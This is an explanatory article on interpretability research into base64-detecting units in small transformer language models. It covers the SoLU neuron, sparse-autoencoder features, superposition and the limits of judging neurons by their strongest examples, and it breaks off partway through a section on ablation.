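# Base64 and other encoded-text neurons in transformer language models

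## Encoded text, tokens, neurons and dictionary features

Base64 neurons are units inside language models that become active on base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary computer data as strings of letters and digits such as Zm9vYmFy. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break these networks into components that people can understand. Their work is harder because many of the internal units have no short description, but a unit that fires on base64 and almost nothing else is easy to describe.

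*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) described the best-known early case, a neuron in a very small model that appears to fire precisely on base64 text. The model used SoLU, an activation function the team designed to give more neurons a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a very small model with an ordinary activation function. The neuron that best tracked base64 in that model also fired on code, HTML and parts of web addresses. But a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's activity into simpler parts, extracted a unit quite specific to base64. In larger autoencoders, that one unit became three and then many. Elhage and colleagues had already seen something similar with hexadecimal, a related encoding, where one neuron in a small model appeared to become several in a larger one.

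Base64 became a standard example because units that respond to it turn up often and are easy to test. Bricken and colleagues found a base64 unit so consistently that they used its presence as a debugging check on new runs. A program can readily score how well a string fits a random draw from 64 known characters, whereas it is hard to write one that decides whether a passage concerns fantasy games. The example has since appeared in surveys such as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), which lists base64 strings alongside DNA sequences and Arabic and Hebrew script to illustrate what sparse autoencoders find.

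### Base64 and hexadecimal

Computers store data as bytes, groups of eight bits. Most possible bytes do not correspond to a printable character, which is a problem for systems that accept only plain text. Base64 solves this by writing the data in 64 characters that these systems accept: the uppercase and lowercase letters, the ten digits, + and /. Because there are 64 characters, each one can represent exactly six bits.

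Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, sets out the standard procedure. The encoder takes three bytes, which make 24 bits, cuts the 24 bits into four groups of six, reads each group as a number from 0 to 63, and looks the number up in a table where 0 is A, 1 is B, 26 is a, 52 is the digit 0, and so on. Three blank spaces make a good example to do by hand. A space is the byte 00100000, so:

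```
three bytes       00100000   00100000   00100000
six-bit groups    001000   000010   000000   100000
values            8        2        0        32
characters        I        C        A        g
```

Three spaces therefore become ICAg, and six become ICAgICAg. The word foo becomes Zm9v. If the last group has fewer than three bytes, the encoder pads the output with =, so a lone f becomes Zg==. A variant for web addresses and file names replaces + and / with a hyphen and an underscore.

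The six-bit groups cross byte boundaries, so the same letter is encoded differently depending on whether it is the first, second or third byte in its group of three. This makes even English text look like noise to a reader once it is encoded, but some patterns survive. A run of spaces produces the same four characters repeatedly, while a compressed image or a cryptographic key produces a nearly random sequence.

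Hexadecimal, which Josefsson also specifies under the name base16, splits each byte into four-bit halves and writes each half as one of sixteen characters, 0–9 and A–F. Three spaces become 202020, and foo becomes 666F6F.

All sixteen hexadecimal characters also belong to the base64 alphabet, so a test that checks only which characters a string contains will accept hexadecimal as base64. Mistaking base64 for hexadecimal is rare, because a base64 string longer than a few characters nearly always contains a letter beyond F.

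Base64 and hexadecimal are both common in the text used to train language models. Base64 appears in web addresses, cryptographic keys, email attachments and images embedded in a web page's source code. Hexadecimal appears in hashes (short fingerprints of files), colour codes and memory addresses. Some developers try to filter this material out. *OpenCoder* (2024), an open recipe for training models that write code, has one rule that targets files in which long unbroken strings take up too large a share, because such strings are often base64 data or hashes, and another that targets files with too many hexadecimal characters. These rules suggest that raw code contains a good deal of encoded text.

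### Tokens

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which range from one character to a whole word. The model reads and predicts one token at a time.

Byte-pair encoding is the usual way to choose a vocabulary of tokens. The algorithm starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new piece. It repeats this step, counting the new pieces too, until the vocabulary reaches the desired size, often tens of thousands of entries. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order.

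Frequent words become single tokens under this scheme. Base64 strings mostly do not repeat, so they contribute few joins, and the tokenizer splits them into short pieces that are in the vocabulary for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues give zf, mF, Gp, Qg and zA as typical base64 tokens.

Two-digit numbers are common in ordinary text, in dates, prices and page numbers, so the vocabulary contains tokens for them, and the tokenizer uses these tokens inside base64 too. Bricken and colleagues point out that when a string contains Bq89mp, the model receives the tokens Bq, 89 and mp, never Bq, 8, 9 and mp. A single-digit token is therefore evidence that the next token is not another digit, even in a perfectly random string. This pattern comes entirely from the tokenizer, not from the encoding, and one of the base64 features reflects it.

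### Inside a one-layer transformer

Most language models are transformers, and large ones have dozens of layers. The base64 neuron reported in 2022 and the base64 feature reported in 2023 both come from one-layer models, which makes them far easier to check.

Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. It works in four steps:

1. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of 128 numbers.
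2. An attention block collects information from earlier tokens and adds it to the vector. No other part of the model moves information from one position to another. A detector for base64 depends on this step, since the token mp could just as well come from the file ending mp3, and only the neighbouring tokens settle the matter.
3. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately and adds its result to the vector.
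4. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

The neurons are in the MLP. Its hidden layer has 512 of them in this model, and each has a list of 128 input weights and a list of 128 output weights. Write r for the vector that reaches the MLP, w for a neuron's input weights, b for a constant and u for its output weights. Then the neuron computes

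```
h = φ(w · r + b)
```

and adds h times u to the vector. The dot product w · r is large when r resembles the pattern in w. The number h is the neuron's activation, and to say that a neuron "fires" is to say that h is clearly above zero. The input weights thus determine when the neuron fires, and the output weights determine what happens when it does.

The symbol φ stands for the activation function. ReLU, the simplest one in common use, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU is a smoothed version, which Elhage and colleagues closely approximate by multiplying the input z by sigmoid(1.7z), where sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. An input of 2 yields about 1.94, and an input of −2 yields about −0.06. A GELU neuron therefore rarely outputs exactly zero, while a ReLU neuron often does.

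The activation function is also the reason to look at individual neurons. The 128 coordinates of the vector between blocks have no special status, because rotating the whole space and the neighbouring weight matrices to match would leave the model's predictions unchanged. The hidden layer of the MLP cannot be rotated this way, because the activation function acts on each of its coordinates separately. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which makes it plausible that single coordinates carry meaning but does not guarantee it.

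### Reading a neuron's effect from the weights

In a one-layer model, only a rescaling step and the unembedding come between the MLP and the logits. The neuron adds h times u to the vector. The unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so if we ignore the rescaling, the neuron adds h times (u multiplied by the unembedding matrix) to the logits. The part in brackets is a list with one number per token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the neuron's logit weights. They don't depend on the text, so anyone with the parameters can compute them without running the model.

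If a neuron has a logit weight of 0.5 for the token zA, an activation of 4 raises the score of zA by 2, which multiplies the odds of zA against any token with an unchanged score by about 7.4. An activation of 8 raises the score by 4. The effect on the score is proportional to the activation h, though h depends on the text in a complicated way.

The rescaling step, layer normalisation, makes this approximate. It subtracts the vector's mean and then divides by a measure of its spread. The subtraction is linear and introduces no error, but the division depends on everything else in the vector, so the same activation can move the logits a little more in one sentence than in another.

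A neuron that fires on base64 strings does not necessarily make base64 tokens more probable, so researchers can check its logit weights as a second line of evidence. This evidence is weaker in a deep model, because later layers process the neuron's output further. In a one-layer model, as Elhage and colleagues stress, the neuron's only effect is its direct effect on the logits.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

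A monosemantic neuron responds to one describable property of the text. Most neurons in ordinary language models are not monosemantic. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties. For example, one neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a layer represents more properties, or features, than it has neurons. It can do so if each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap somewhat. For example, a layer with two coordinates can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, namely (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature's reading is the dot product of the activations with its direction, with negative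 results set to zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two dot products are −0.5, which become zero, so all three readings are correct. If two features are present at strength 1, each reads 0.5, which is too low. But if features are rare, two of them seldom occur together, so the layer can represent three features in two coordinates with little error.

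The first coordinate in that example, though, changes with all three features, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. Base64 is a natural candidate for this sort of sharing because it is rare and hardly ever occurs in the same place as Korean or dialogue.

Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity researchers observe, but polysemanticity can also occur without it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy model that has a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss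 of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions and not neurons, one needs a way to find the directions. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the MLP's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its input is x, the list of 512 neuron activations at one token. It has two stages:

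```
encoder:   f = ReLU( W_e (x − b_d) + b_e )
decoder:   x̂ = W_d f + b_d
```

Training sets the weight matrices W_e and W_d and the vectors of constants b_e and b_d. The encoder subtracts b_d from the input x, multiplies by W_e, adds b_e and sets negative results to zero. The result, f, is a list of m numbers, where m is the dictionary size. The decoder then builds x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of W_d is a direction in the space of neuron activations, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by f. A dictionary feature is one such direction, d_i, together with its activation f_i on each token.

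Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

```
L = average over x of  ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ ‖f‖₁
```

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations, which the ReLU keeps from being negative, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. The penalty pushes nearly all features to zero on any given token. A larger λ leaves fewer features active at once but makes the reconstruction worse. The columns of W_d must have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the activations and stretch the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the features sparser.

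Bricken and colleagues ran the transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile, recorded the MLP's activations at 250 tokens in each, and trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion of the resulting vectors. This training data doesn't include the tokens the transformer predicts, so a feature's logit weights are an independent check on the feature, just as a neuron's are on the neuron. Bricken and colleagues compute a feature's logit weights by passing the direction d_i through the MLP's output weights, an approximation of the layer normalisation, and the unembedding matrix.

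Each feature has a three-part label. In A/1/2357, the paper's main base64 feature, A is the transformer, 1 is the training run that produced the dictionary, and 2357 is the feature's number in that dictionary. A second transformer, B, has the same design and training data but started from different random weights. The runs A/0 to A/5 share one value of λ and differ in dictionary size. A/0 has 512 features, as many as the layer has neurons; A/1 has 4,096; A/2 has 16,384; and A/5 has 131,072. A label such as A/neurons/32 refers to an actual neuron of transformer A.

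## The base64 neuron in a one-layer SoLU model

Sparse autoencoders are used to search a trained model's activations for units that are easier to interpret than its neurons. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic instead changed the model to make the neurons themselves easier to interpret, because they had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer of ordinary transformers despite considerable effort. They replaced the activation function, trained models ranging from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), and examined what individual neurons responded to. They found the base64 neuron in a one-layer model.

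### From GELU to SoLU

The sigmoid in GELU works like a gate that opens for positive inputs and closes for negative ones. Each neuron has its own gate, which the other neurons don't affect.

The sigmoid of x equals exp(x) / (exp(x) + 1), which is what softmax gives for a choice between two options with scores x and 0. Softmax works for any number of options, so there is a natural way to extend GELU. SoLU drops the factor of 1.7 and replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over all n neurons in the layer:

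```
GELU:   output_i  ≈  x_i · sigmoid(1.7 x_i)
SoLU:   output_i  =  x_i · exp(x_i) / (exp(x_1) + … + exp(x_n))
```

The gates of all the neurons in the layer add up to 1, so one gate can increase only if others decrease. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this effect with layers of four neurons. The table shows their three examples, calculated to two decimals, with GELU's outputs for the same inputs.

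| Inputs | GELU output | SoLU output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the top row, exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(1) is about 2.7, so the four exponentials add up to 114.6. Each neuron with input 4 gets a gate of 54.6 / 114.6, or 0.48, and each neuron with input 1 gets a gate of 0.02. The two neurons with input 4 therefore produce nearly all of the output, in equal shares.

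The other two rows matter more for superposition. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) can represent a feature with its own neuron, and (1, 1, 1, 1) a feature spread over four neurons. The input vectors have lengths 4 and 2. GELU changes these little, to 4 and 1.7, but SoLU changes them to 3.79 and 0.5, which makes the feature with its own neuron more than seven times as strong as the spread-out one. Superposition requires features to be spread over several neurons, and SoLU weakens features that are spread this way. It was designed in the hope that training would then give more features a neuron of their own.

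The shared softmax also makes a single neuron harder to interpret. In a ReLU or GELU model, a neuron's activation depends only on its own input. A SoLU neuron with input 4 outputs 3.79 when the layer's three other neurons have input 0, but if one of those inputs rises to 8, its output falls to 0.07, though its own input is still 4. A SoLU neuron can therefore have a low output on text that matches its input weights well, because another neuron matches better.

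### The extra layer normalisation

On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but it made models worse at predicting text. Elhage and colleagues found that SoLU models performed about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and that the loss was greater in larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts this result for an activation function that discourages superposition.

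They removed the penalty by adding a layer normalisation directly after SoLU. At every size they trained, a SoLU model with this addition performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. Losses mostly differed by about 0.01, against a total loss of 1.6 to 3. Results on standard tests were mixed, with the SoLU models better at arithmetic and the ordinary ones better at trivia questions. Training slowed by less than 1%.

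They had added the normalisation in the hope that it would fix problems with the scale of the activations. They later came to suspect that it helped partly for a less welcome reason. Because layer normalisation divides by the spread of a vector, it gives the same result if every number in the vector shrinks by the same factor. But the sum at the bottom of the SoLU formula is exactly such a factor, because all the neurons in the layer share it. Hence

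```
LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))
```

and the softmax denominator has no effect on anything downstream. Within a single vector, large inputs still dwarf small ones, because the exponential grows so fast. What disappears is the penalty on a vector that has no large inputs at all.

For example, SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0), where one neuron dominates, into (3.79, 0, 0, 0), and it turns (1, −1, 1, −1), where the signal is spread evenly, into (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). The second vector is now about a sixth as long as the first. Layer normalisation (leaving out its learned scaling) then turns them into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and (1, −1, 1, −1), which have the same length. In this case, the second vector is also back to its original values.

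Elhage and colleagues interpret the activations before this extra normalisation, but the rest of the model receives the activations after it. This difference is the main reason for doubt about SoLU neurons, including the base64 one.

### The neuron and the evidence for it

Elhage and colleagues came across the base64 neuron while browsing the one-layer model. The model also has a neuron for text in capitals and another for a number followed by a comma, as in 25,000.

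The passages on which the neuron fires most strongly were base64, and its logit weights are further evidence that it is a base64 neuron. When active, it raises the scores of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lowers the scores of a number of English words.

Together these suggest a simple rule: if the current text is base64, the next token is more likely to be base64 too. The rule is useful because base64 strings are usually long. A model is unlikely to predict which fragment comes next in an encoded image, but it can assign less probability to words like "the" and "and".

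The logit weights provide a check on the base64 interpretation. If the neuron detected web addresses, and the passages happened to be addresses containing encoded strings, it would be expected to raise things like slashes, "www" and file endings. The preference for mixed case also counts against a hexadecimal detector, since software normally writes hexadecimal in all capitals or all lowercase.

The check is imprecise, though, because the logit weights describe the effect of one unit of activation after the extra normalisation, while the passages show where the neuron is active before it. That normalisation also adds a second rescaling step to the one before the unembedding, so the neuron's effect on the logits is less linear in a SoLU model than in a ReLU one.

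Strong examples and logit weights are also not enough to determine the neuron's specificity (how often the text is base64 when the neuron fires) or its sensitivity (how often the neuron fires when the text is base64).

A neuron's strongest examples can make it look much more specific than it is. Suppose one token in a thousand is base64, and a hypothetical neuron fires strongly on all of those tokens and weakly on 1% of all other tokens. In a million tokens, it fires on 1,000 base64 tokens and 9,990 others. Only about 9% of its firings are on base64, yet all of its strongest examples are base64. The published evidence doesn't suggest that the SoLU neuron is this unspecific, but it can't rule this out because it doesn't cover weak activations.

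The neuron's sensitivity to base64 is equally uncertain. It might respond to base64 in web addresses but not in cryptographic keys, or competition between neurons might suppress it wherever another neuron has a larger input. Examining only passages where the neuron fires cannot reveal these cases.

Base64 is one of the few properties for which both would have been easy to measure. Elhage and colleagues mention that they explored comparing neurons with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, but their evidence for the base64 neuron doesn't include such a comparison. They present the neuron as part of an open-ended exploration and say they are not highly confident in most of their theories about individual neurons.

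### The blinded study

An ordinary model might also have a few clean neurons, so finding one in a SoLU model doesn't show that SoLU works. Elhage and colleagues therefore compared randomly selected neurons from both kinds of model. At each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), they drew 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model that was otherwise the same, for 600 neurons in all.

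Three members of the team served as judges. For each neuron, a judge typically saw 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron fired heavily. Shades of red marked how strongly it fired on each token. The judge had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The neurons came in random order, and the judges did not know which model a neuron belonged to.

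In the models with up to 40 layers, the judges marked about 35% of the ordinary neurons (roughly 84 of 240 across the four sizes) and about 60% of the SoLU neurons (roughly 144 of 240) as interpretable. This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons on each side, that is about 20 against 25, a difference chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. They suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a judge can't work out in two minutes. They also suggest that something about training very deep models may weaken the effect of SoLU.

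The team also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra layer normalisation but not SoLU. This model scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. So the normalisation alone may account for a good part of the improvement at that size, which weakens the idea that competition between neurons explains all of it. However, this evidence comes from only 60 neurons in one model, and the team did not repeat the control at other sizes.

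The judges also disagreed about the ordinary models. Two of them found about 40% of the ordinary neurons interpretable and the third only about 20%, while all three put the SoLU neurons at about 60%. When the team discussed this afterwards, they found that the third judge had a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore small activations. SoLU shrinks small activations before the point where the judges looked, so a judge who cares about them would find fewer to object to. The third judge's larger gap therefore may not show that SoLU does even better under a stricter standard.

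The study offers only indirect support for the interpretation of the base64 neuron. It suggests that a randomly chosen neuron in a small SoLU model is more likely than not to look like a detector for one thing. Both findings rely on judging neurons by the examples that activate them most strongly, so any weakness in that method affects both.

### What the strongest examples leave out

The blinded study shows that a neuron reacts strongly to a property much better than it shows that the neuron reacts only to that property. Elhage and colleagues came to think so themselves. In a caveat added after publication, they write that top examples only provide information about whether a neuron is monosemantic when it activates strongly. They had hoped that most neurons that look monosemantic at high activations would also be monosemantic at lower ones. Further experiments made them less optimistic,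 especially about models designed to make large activations monosemantic.

SoLU keeps a few activations large and shrinks the rest, and the judges looked at the large ones. A high score might mean that the neurons have become monosemantic, or that the mixing of unrelated features has moved into the small activations, which the judges didn't examine.

The team's original write-up already noted a related gap, which was that the judges saw no negative examples (passages that fit the supposed pattern but don't activate the neuron) unless one happened to be in the same snippet as a firing. A neuron that responds to only a fraction of base64 would therefore have passed as a base64 neuron.

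*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that top examples can mislead. BERT, a Google language model, turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The sentences that gave the highest values for coordinate 221 of this vector differed between datasets. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have been confident in a wrong explanation of the coordinate.

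They then checked how easily such patterns arise. Two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a coordinate, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction in the space, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. So a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activate a unit doesn't prove that the unit is special, because a random direction will usually have one too. Across four datasets, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average.

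This applies only partly to SoLU neurons. The 768 numbers are coordinates of a vector passed between blocks, so they have no privileged basis and should do no better than random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues also accepted a pattern if it covered three sentences out of ten, while the SoLU judges required it to cover 80% of the strongest activations and rejected about two thirds of the ordinary neurons.

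The problem with datasets does apply here. A neuron's strongest examples show whichever trigger activates it most in the sampled text, so if that text contains plenty of base64, a weaker second trigger would not appear among them. An obvious test would be to remove all the base64 from a sample and see what then activates the neuron most, but the published case for the neuron doesn't include this test.

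Researchers have since found units whose apparent meaning changes with the strength of activation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron in an image model that activates most strongly on snow and less strongly on dogs. Methods that explain only the top activations miss the dogs. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that some polysemantic neurons respond to different concepts in partly separate ranges of activation, while in others the ranges overlap completely. If the base64 neuron also responded to other concepts in a separate, lower range, its top examples would look the same as they do now.

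### Features hidden by layer normalisation

There is also some direct evidence of problems at low activations in SoLU models. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models contain two tiers of features. Some line up with single neurons and dominate the layer whenever they are present. Others are spread over many neurons. SoLU shrinks these, but the extra layer normalisation scales them back up when no dominant feature is present. The example of (1, −1, 1, −1) shows how this could happen.

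To look for the second tier, they collected examples from across a neuron's full activation range, both before and after the normalisation. After looking at a variety of neurons, they had the impression that the examples collected after normalisation included many more that did not fit the neuron's apparent meaning, mostly where the neuron was only slightly active.

One member of the team then tried to test this more rigorously on a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body, as in "left hand". He sorted around a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalisation than before it. The test was informal, as it covered only one neuron and was not blinded. But the team found the effect striking enough to believe it was real, and it is what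 one would expect if the normalisation restores features that SoLU had suppressed.

If the base64 neuron behaves in the same way, its small activations on ordinary text belong to features spread over the layer. These activations are tiny before the normalisation, so the neuron looks inactive, but afterwards they may be large enough to affect the prediction. The neuron would still be a good detector of base64 when it fires strongly, but it would also help represent other features.

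Elhage and colleagues call SoLU a double-edged sword for this reason. Compared with an ordinary model, it makes some features easier to study and probably makes others harder. They seem to have worried most that someone who looked only at the activations before the normalisation could believe they had understood every feature in the layer.

"Softmax Linear Units" also treats the drop and recovery in performance as evidence for the superposition hypothesis, since performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the normalisation let them through again. The paper calls this evidence circumstantial, which seems right, because the normalisation may also have helped as originally intended, by keeping the activations at a workable scale, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

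### SoLU after 2022

Researchers made modest use of SoLU models. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which presents an automatic method for describing neurons, used a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons in each layer, on the grounds that more of its neurons each represent a single feature. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared small SoLU and GELU models by stitching, which means joining the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a learned linear map. Two SoLU models stitched together better than two GELU models did, a difference that hardly showed in tests of ordinary performance.

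SoLU transformers are uncommon, however, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats this as a limitation of methods that depend on them. An explanation of a SoLU neuron reveals little about the models people use if those models have a different activation function.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe SoLU as an earlier attempt at building interpretable models, and say its main limitation is the features smuggled through layer normalisation. They conclude that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition. They then discuss an approach that constrains the whole network. During training, it keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest, sometimes more than 99% of the total, to zero, so that each neuron receives input from only a few others. The resulting circuits are much smaller and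 easier to follow, but the models perform worse for their size, cost much more to train, and are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

By October 2023, Anthropic's team had given up on changing the architecture to remove superposition. Bricken and colleagues had expected that a model without superposition would be possible but would predict text less well, which they would have accepted for the sake of research. After their experiments with very sparse activations still produced polysemantic neurons, they concluded that the approach was "fundamentally non-viable" for language models. They returned to a one-layer transformer with an ordinary ReLU and looked for base64 in directions in its activation space rather than in individual neurons.

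## The base64 feature a sparse autoencoder found in a one-layer ReLU model

The published evidence for the SoLU neuron covers only its strongest activations. For their base64 feature, A/1/2357, Bricken and colleagues looked at examples from its whole range of activations, compared it with an independent test for base64, and changed its value to see how the model's predictions changed.

The dictionary A/1 has 4,096 features, eight for each of the layer's neurons. Some are not usable, since 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The dictionary also misses some of what the layer does. When the team replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides.

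Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked A/1/2357 and a few similar features because these were easy to test. The feature is evidence that a sparse autoencoder can find a clean base64 unit in an ordinary model, but not that most features are equally clean.

### A score for base64 text

To test the feature on millions of tokens, the team needed a program that could estimate how likely a string is to be base64. They used the following score:

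```
score(s) = log( P(s | base64) / P(s) )
```

The numerator is the probability of the string s in random base64. Each character in the base64 alphabet has probability 1/64, any other character has probability 10⁻¹⁰, and the program multiplies these together. The denominator is the probability of the string in ordinary text, which the program estimates by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the dataset. A positive score means that the string is more probable under random base64 than under a random draw of tokens from the dataset.

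They chose a logarithm because a feature affects the logits linearly, and logits behave like log-probabilities. One might therefore expect a feature that helps with prediction to track a log-likelihood.

The table shows how the score works. The token frequencies are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Characters | Invented frequency | Probability under base64 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
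| zA | 2 | 0.000001 | 0.00024 | 5.5 |
| fr | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00024 | 0.9 |
| function | 8 | 0.0001 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | −24.1 |

All three tokens consist entirely of base64 characters. "function" scores very low because it is long, and each additional character divides its probability under base64 by 64. A two-character token scores above zero if it makes up less than about one in 4,096 tokens, and a three-character token only if it makes up less than about one in 262,000. Short, rare fragments therefore score high, and tokenizers usually split base64 into such fragments.

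The tokens zA and fr are equally probable in random base64, but fr is also a common abbreviation for French. With the invented frequencies, fr is 100 times as common as zA in the dataset, so its score is lower by ln 100, or 4.6. If fr were slightly more common, its score would be negative. There is no sharp line between base64 tokens and other tokens, because any token made of English letters could appear in a base64 string. Arabic tokens are easier to classify because a token either belongs to the Arabic script or doesn't.

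Context helps settle the unclear cases. A feature can respond to earlier tokens as well as the current one, so the program scores strings of different lengths that all end at the current token and keeps the highest score. If fr comes directly after zA, the two-token string scores 5.5 + 0.9 = 6.4. If fr comes after a quotation mark, as in lang="fr", including the quotation mark would lower the score sharply because it isn't in the base64 alphabet, so the highest score is the 0.9 that fr gets by itself.

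The score is also sometimes wrong, because it compares base64 only with ordinary text, so anything else that looks unlike ordinary text can score highly. For example, a hexadecimal string of 16 characters, split into eight two-character tokens that each have a frequency of 0.00001, scores nearly 26, with each token adding about 3.2. But a model of random hexadecimal, with a probability of 1/16 for each character, would make the same string about 4 billion times as probable as the base64 model does.

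The program can also reject real base64 that isn't random. The string ICAgICAg, which encodes six spaces, is common enough to have its own token. Even if its frequency were only one in 10 million, the string would score about −17 by itself, because the program treats it as eight random characters.

### Specificity and the low correlation

To test specificity, Bricken and colleagues plotted how often the feature fires at each strength and coloured the plot by the base64 score. They also drew random examples from each activation level. They concluded from both that the feature is quite specific to base64.

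This is better evidence than there is for the SoLU neuron because it includes weak activations. However, the paper doesn't report what percentage of the tokens that activate the feature are base64, as it does for its Arabic feature. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires. That share is 98% when the feature's activation is above 5 but only 25% when the feature is barely active. The team says more generally that some polysemanticity may remain at low activations, and their base64 results don't rule this out.

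Errors in the score also affect the plot. If the feature fired on hexadecimal, the plot would show those tokens as base64, and the feature would look more specific than it is. The random examples and the dictionary's separate hexadecimal feature, A/1/3817, are partial checks on this.

The correlation between the score and the feature's activation is only 0.38. It is 0.74 for the Arabic feature, 0.55 for a Hebrew feature and 0.8 for a DNA feature, though the team first converted the DNA score to a simple yes or no. Bricken and colleagues think the base64 correlation is low mostly because the score is too broad, and they give hexadecimal as an example.

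A rough calculation shows that a feature can fire only on base64 and still have a correlation of just 0.38 with the score. Suppose the score and the feature are each either on or off, and both are rarely on. If text counts as base64 when the score is on, their correlation is approximately the square root of specificity times sensitivity. A correlation of 0.38 means that the product is about 0.14. A feature that fires only when the score is on, and on 14% of that text, would produce this correlation, but so would a feature with a specificity of 50% and a sensitivity of 29%. The correlation can't distinguish between these cases, so the argument for specificity depends on the plot and the examples.

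Part of the low correlation must come from the feature itself, because it doesn't fire on single digits inside base64 strings. Those digits activate a sibling feature instead. Bricken and colleagues say they built a similar score for hexadecimal but didn't use it in the paper. They could have used it to remove strings that fit hexadecimal better, then recalculated the correlation to test their explanation directly.

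### The feature's effect on the next token

Most tokens have logit weights near zero for this feature, but a separate, smaller group has clearly positive weights. The tokens in this group are fragments highly specific to base64, so the feature makes further base64 more likely when it is active.

Bricken and colleagues attribute most of the variation around zero to interference. Ideally, these tokens' scores would not change, but the model can't set every weight independently. All the scores depend on the same 128 numbers, so a change that raises the scores of base64 fragments also moves other scores a little.

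The token fr illustrates why the two groups overlap more than they do for Arabic. Suppose fr and zA are equally likely to come next in a base64 string, but without the feature the model would make fr 100 times as probable as zA. The feature then needs to raise zA's score by 4.6 more than it raises fr's. This is the same difference as in the table above, because both calculations compare a token's probability in base64 with its probability elsewhere. One would therefore expect a good base64 feature to give fr a modest weight.

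Logit weights could still give a misleading picture of how much the model uses the feature. Bricken and colleagues list three ways this could happen:

- The weights might be too small to matter even after multiplication by the activation.
- The feature might fire only where other features have already made the same tokens extremely unlikely.
- The approximation of the layer normalisation might be poor.

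They checked for these problems by changing the feature's value and running the rest of the model.

### Ablation and pinning

Ablation means removing a feature and measuring how the predictions change. Bricken and colleagues run the model on a passage as far as the MLP and use the autoencoder to compute the activation f_i of the feature at every token. They then replace the MLP's activations x with

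```
x − f_i d_i
```

where d_i is the feature's direction, and run the rest of the model as usual. This changes the original activations, not the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, so errors in the reconstruction of the other features don't affect the result.

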